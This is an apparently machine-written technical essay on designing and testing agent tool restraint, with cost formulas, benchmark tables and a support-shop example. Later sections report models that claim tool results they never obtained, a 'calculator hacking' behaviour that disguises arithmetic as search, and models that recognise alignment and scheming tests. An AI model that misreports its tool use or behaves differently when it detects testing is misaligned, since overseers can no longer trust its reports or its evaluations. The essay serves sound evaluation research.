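The most obvious objection to removing a tool is that someone will need it. The agent then fails, hands the task to a person, or improvises. Improvising can be worse than the call the developer wanted to prevent. For example, an agent without an address-change tool might cancel the order and place a new one. Removing tools also prevents some calls that users would have liked. People who reviewed 340 of the extra look-ups in *OverAct* judged 71% unwanted but welcomed 12%.

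The tool set also needs regular upkeep. Someone has to write the contracts, keep the search index current and revise the set when the work changes. Even a simple risk label takes judgement. An independent rater checked 150 of Parkinson and colleagues' labels, which had three levels of privilege, and chose a different level for 18% of the tools. Changing the set mid-session can also force the provider to process the whole context again at full price. Anthropic's tool search avoids this by leaving deferred definitions out of the initial prompt.

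### A support agent with twenty tools

Suppose an online shop's support agent has twenty tools, and a customer asks why a parcel is late. The agent needs two of them, one to find the order and one to track the parcel. The shop can't choose tools for this question alone, because the next customer may want a refund. For each tool, the shop can ask how often the agent needs it, how much harm misuse would do, and what would happen without it. The entries below are illustrative.

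| Tool | Need | Harm of misuse | Cost of absence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find order | Most chats | Low | High | Always show |
| Track parcel | Many | Low | High | Always show |
| Search help pages | Many | Very low | Medium | Always show |
| Hand over to staff | Some | Staff time | Very high | Always show |
| View customer profile | Some | Privacy | Medium | Load on demand |
| View past orders | Some | Privacy | Medium | Load on demand |
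| View invoice | Some | Privacy | Medium | Load on demand |
| Check stock | Some | Very low | Low | Load on demand |
| Check return status | Some | Low | Medium | Load on demand |
| Create return label | Some | Postage | Medium | Load on demand |
| Change delivery address | Some | Stolen parcel | Medium | Show after identity check |
| Cancel order | Some | Lost order | Medium | Show after customer confirms |
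| Issue refund | Some | Lost money | Medium | Show after charge check; staff approve large sums |
| Apply discount | Few | Lost money | Low | Staff approve |
| Email customer | Few | Can't be recalled | Low, as the chat is open | Remove |
| Change payment method | Few | Fraud | Low, as the website does it | Remove |
| Close account | Very few | Hard to undo | Low | Remove |
| Export customer data | Very few | Severe | Low | Remove |
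| Query the database | Very few | Severe | Low, given the look-ups above | Remove |
| Run commands | None | Severe | None | Remove |

For the late parcel, the agent starts with four tools and a search function for finding others. The search is useful mainly because the tools for profiles, invoices and past orders are similar to the order look-up, and agents made extra calls to tools of this kind in *OverAct*. Saving tokens wouldn't justify the search on its own, since twenty definitions at 395 tokens each take up 7,900 tokens, less than the 10,000 at which Anthropic recommends tool search.

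For the borderline tools, a rough calculation helps. Let *f* be the share of conversations that need the tool, *A* the cost when it is missing, *m* the probability of misuse in a conversation that doesn't need it, *H* the harm of that misuse, and *d* the cost of carrying the definition. Showing the tool all the time beats removing it if

$$f A > (1-f)\,m H + d$$

Suppose 5% of conversations need a refund, and each of those takes $6 of staff time if the agent has no refund tool. With the tool, the agent wrongly refunds $80 in one of every 1,000 other conversations, and including the tool's definition costs half a cent per conversation. Showing the tool then saves 30 cents per conversation and costs about 8 cents, so removing it would be a mistake. Showing it only after the agent has checked the charge should keep most of the saving and prevent many of the wrong refunds. The check has to use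 the shop's payment records, because otherwise a customer could get access to the tool by writing that a manager had approved the refund.

For closing accounts, by contrast, leaving the tool out costs less than including it. If one conversation in 1,000 needs the tool, leaving it out costs 0.6 cents per conversation at the same $6. Including it costs 2 cents per conversation if a wrongful closure does $200 of harm once in 10,000 conversations. Both results depend on the agent having a tool for handing over to staff, because then any other missing tool takes up only a few minutes of someone's time. Without the handover tool, the shop would have to give the agent much more power.

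## Testing an agent's restraint

A test of restraint has to measure more than the number of tool calls, because that number can fall for different reasons. Suppose a developer changes an agent's tools or instructions, and its calls fall by half. The agent may have become more restrained, calling tools only when a task needs them, or it may have become reluctant to call any tool. The change may also have broken something, such as the format of the calls, so that the agent can no longer do the task.

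### Crossing two conditions

The basic design uses tasks that need the tool and tasks that don't, and gives the agent each task with and without the tool.

| | Tool removed | Tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Task doesn't need the tool | Should answer correctly | Should answer correctly without a call |
| Task needs the tool | Should fail, or admit that it can't do the task | Should call the tool and answer correctly |

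An agent that rarely calls a tool does well on tasks that don't need one and badly on tasks that do. An agent that can't use the tool properly shows the same pattern. Running the tasks again with a required tool call distinguishes the two, because only the agent that can use the tool will then succeed.

Paturi and colleagues ran three of the four conditions. They didn't remove the tool and ask the questions meant for it. Some of those questions hardly seem to need a tool, such as translating "Good morning" into French, converting 5 miles to kilometres and naming the winner of the 2019 UK general election. When they told GPT-OSS 20B that tools were optional, its calls on the questions meant for the tool fell by 22 percentage points but its correct answers fell by only 4.8, so many of the calls it skipped were probably unnecessary.

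The wording of each task and all other settings should stay the same when the tool is removed. Identically worded tasks can also differ in whether they need the tool, as when an agent is asked for a bank balance that may have changed since it last checked.

To decide whether a model needs the tool for a task, researchers should run that model on the task repeatedly without it. The temperature of those runs matters little. When Cheng and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.9, the average share of arithmetic problems that needed a calculator rose only from 29.9% to 33.3%. Tasks that a model gets right in seven or eight runs out of ten belong neither with those that need the tool nor with those that don't, and it is best to report them separately. Asking the model whether it needs the tool is a poor substitute for these runs, and asking in the same conversation can change whether it calls the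 tool.

### What to record

The test should separately record the calls the model proposes, the calls the harness executes, the final answer and any side effects. If the harness blocks a forbidden payment, for instance, the payment won't appear in the log of executed calls, even though the model tried to make it.

A model can also write as if it had used a tool when it hasn't. In *ToolFailBench*, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b had no valid executed calls on tasks that needed a tool, but some of their answers cited a tool by name and gave plausible values. Someone who read only the log would miss this and think the models had held back. Soni notes that the software that detects tool calls may have missed some from mistral-7b, which is another reason to keep the raw output.

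Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, score the choice of tool, the arguments, the handling of results and overall success separately, because overall success alone doesn't show where a failure began. Across seven models, disturbances to the tools' output were the main source of failure. *Before the Fall* locates failures by replaying a run from partway through and comparing the chance of failure from there with the chance from the start. If an agent usually succeeds from the start but usually fails once it has cancelled a booking, the failure began at or before the cancellation.

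### Two agents and 400 tasks

In this invented example, two agents each attempt 200 tasks that need a tool and 200 that don't, with the tool available throughout.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls on tasks that need the tool | 190 of 200 | 150 of 200 |
| Calls on tasks that don't | 80 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Missed-call rate | 5% | 25% |
| Unneeded-call rate | 40% | 10% |
| Difference between call rates | 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 | 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65 |

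The last row shows how strongly an agent's calls depend on need, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agent B scores higher, although it misses five times as many needed calls.

With *n* tasks and an observed rate *p*, an approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives unneeded-call rates of 0.40 ± 0.07 for agent A and 0.10 ± 0.04 for agent B, so agent A clearly makes more unneeded calls. Agent B's lead of 0.10 in the last row is much less certain. If we treat all the results as independent, the interval for that lead is also about ±0.10, so the true lead could be close to zero.

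Which agent is better depends on what the errors cost. Let an unneeded call cost 1 unit and a missed call cost *k* units. Agent A's errors then cost 80 + 10*k* and agent B's cost 20 + 50*k*. The totals are equal when

$$80 + 10k = 20 + 50k, \qquad k = 1.5$$

Agent B is better if a missed call costs less than 1.5 times as much as an unneeded one, and agent A is better if it costs more. For a web search, an unneeded call costs about a cent and a missed one can produce a wrong answer, so agent A is clearly better. For the online shop's refund tool, a wrong refund cost $80 and a missed one cost $6 of staff time, so *k* is 0.075 and agent B is much better.

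The break-even point also depends on how often real tasks need the tool. In the test, half of them do. If the share in practice is *s*, the break-even point becomes

$$k = 1.5 \times \frac{1-s}{s}$$

When only one task in ten needs the tool, agent A is better only if a missed call is more than 13.5 times as harmful as an unneeded one. Published test results should therefore include both error rates, so that developers can judge how harmful each error is for them and account for their own mix of tasks.

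### Comparing results task by task

Suppose a developer rewrites a tool's description, and an agent's unneeded calls fall from 40 to 30 on the same 200 tasks. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, the fall is 5 percentage points with a margin of error of about ±7 points, so it doesn't show that the new description helped.

But the developer also knows which tasks changed. If all 30 remaining calls are on tasks where the agent also called before, ten tasks improved and none got worse. If the new description made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and all ten would go the same way only 0.2% of the time. If instead only 10 tasks had a call both before and after, 30 tasks improved and 20 got worse, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 20% of the time. The averages are the same in both cases, but only the first is good evidence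 that the new description helped.

This comparison is called McNemar's test, and Liu and colleagues used it in *AGENTABSTAIN* to compare models on the same pairs of tasks. Looking at individual tasks can also reveal changes that cancel out. In the experiment by Paturi and colleagues, for example, an earlier tool call restored some answers and made others wrong.

### How restraint tests mislead

A benchmark that scores only completed tasks can make a less restrained agent look better. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, GPT-5.5 completed more of the tasks it should have than GPT-5 did, but correctly held back less often. Open-weight and closed models completed almost the same share of tasks (81.2% and 79.6%), but the closed models correctly held back more often (62.4% compared with 53.1%). The two groups mostly ran in different harnesses, but Liu and colleagues found that switching harnesses for four of the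 models didn't remove the gap.

An agent may appear to show restraint only because it can't do the task. Liu and colleagues therefore report how often each agent held back on pairs of tasks where it had completed the other task. On this measure, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 77.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, although they tied on the share of pairs they got entirely right. Each agent is scored on a different set of pairs, so small differences between agents mean little.

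A test of restraint should check the agent's answer as well as whether it avoided using a tool. If only tool use were scored, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would look restrained even though it fails to answer easy questions. The tools also have to be tempting, with parameters that fit the request, because models reject randomly drawn tools too easily.

Labels that are the same for every model can make good judgement look like overuse. Suppose a test labels 200 questions as not needing a calculator, but a small model can't reliably answer 60 of them without one. If it uses the calculator on exactly those 60, its measured rate of unneeded calls is 30%, even though it needed every call. A stronger model that could reliably answer all 200 unaided but still used the calculator on 60 would get the same score, and all 60 of its calls would be unnecessary.

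Researchers who choose tasks by how well a model scores without the tool also need to run the no-tool control again, so that lucky runs during task selection don't make the tool look harmful.

A single run also can't show whether an agent overuses a tool on particular tasks or across all of them. Agent A, with 80 calls on 200 tasks, might always call the tool on the same 80 tasks, or it might have a 40% chance of calling it on each task. Over five runs, the first kind of agent would call the tool every time on 80 tasks, and the second would do so on only about two. A developer could study the 80 tasks for a common trigger, while the second pattern suggests a general habit. Five runs of 200 tasks still cover only 200 different tasks, so the intervals shouldn't shrink as if there were 1,000.

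Running a model once at temperature 0, as Soni did, makes results easier to reproduce but can't show how close the model came to making the opposite choice on each task. Soni also reran QwQ-32B at a higher temperature, and its rate of correct tool use went from 75.5% to 75.6%. This suggests that the average is stable, but results on individual tasks could still have changed in both directions and offset each other.

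### What ToolFailBench separates

*ToolFailBench*, which Soni presented at workshops of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), distinguishes several failures that a single score would combine. Besides the 250 questions that models should answer directly, it has 750 tasks that need a tool. On these tasks, the simulated tool returns a value that differs from the one a model is likely to remember. For example, a stock-price tool might return $247.83 when the model's training data suggests about $180. An answer of $180 then suggests that the model relied on memory.

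In each test, the model first decides whether to call a tool. If it calls one, it then writes its answer with further calls switched off. A program and two judge models then label the result by majority vote. On tasks that need a tool, the model can skip the call, ignore the result, add invented data or use the tool correctly. The table gives the results for seven of the 19 models.

| Model | Skipped the call | Ignored the result | Invented data | Used the tool correctly | Unneeded calls on direct questions |
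|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 86.3% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 79.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 79.1% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 24.9% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 71.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 65.3% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 62.6% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 47.3% | 98.4% |

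Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B have similar rates of correct tool use, but only the Llama model makes unneeded calls. A test without the direct questions would not have shown this difference, which is the biggest between them. Most of the other models fail by far most often by skipping calls, so reducing their tool use further would not address their main problem.

Llama-3.1-8B seems to call tools less often when it needs them than when it doesn't. The labels may partly explain this, because the judges were instructed to count a call to the wrong tool as a skipped call. Its 20.6% could include many cases in which it called the wrong tool.

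Models also ignored tool results more often in some fields than in others. By the program's labels, the median rate among the 17 non-Llama models was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered share prices compete with the tool's values, but warns that the difference may depend on the values chosen.

The benchmark doesn't test models without tools available. This matters little for the 17 models that rarely made unneeded calls, because they answered more than 95% of the direct questions correctly without using a tool. Llama-3.1-8B answered none of them correctly without a call, so the results don't show how many it could have answered if it had no tools. Each task also has only one user request, so the near-zero rates of unneeded calls may not hold for longer tasks.

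### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The traditional tests included coding, mathematics and alignment tests. The model's reasoning suggested that it recognized them by obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

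A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested during the task. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 26.8% of runs on tests of scheming and 1.2% on tests of reward hacking, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that it didn't. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found stated awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or mentioned them less often.

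OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Its effect on unneeded tool calls is harder to predict. A model that suspects a test might avoid a call because it expects a trap, or make one because it assumes it is meant to use the tool. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which changing a model's awareness of testing altered its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

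Comparing the same question with and without the tool partly solves this problem, since both versions look like a test. But offering a place lookup with a question about Australia's capital could itself be a clue that this is a test. Researchers can check for this by rewriting some tasks to read like real requests and seeing whether the rate of unneeded calls changes.

### Do test results predict deployment?

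Williams and colleagues also provide the closest evidence on this question. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. The forecasts correlated strongly with the real rates across three GPT-5-series releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour (*r* = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

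Much of that correlation could come from knowing which problems are common and which are rare. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the rates hadn't changed since GPT-5.2. They were more useful when rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For disallowed content, they predicted the direction of such changes in 12 of 13 cases, while a traditional test of difficult prompts did so in 7.

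One of the tracked problems, "calculator hacking", is close to an irrelevant tool call. The model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. This was the largest error for that model, and the previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a better guess. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Their method would still have revealed the problem before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, so the method can detect a new kind of unneeded call even when its forecast of the rate is wrong.

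Even at 35.2 per 100,000, a sample of 250 ordinary replies would have only about an 8% chance of including a case. Likewise, a model that makes no unneeded calls on 250 questions, as twelve models did in *ToolFailBench*, could still have a true rate as high as 1.2% on similar questions. That rate would be harmless for a search tool but a serious problem for a tool that closes accounts.

Testing powerful tools on realistic work is difficult because the agent's calls could do real damage. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. Without extra help for the simulator, a judge model picked the simulated run as the real one in 11.6% of comparisons. After they gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, records of past tool results and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, very close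 to the 50% expected from guessing.
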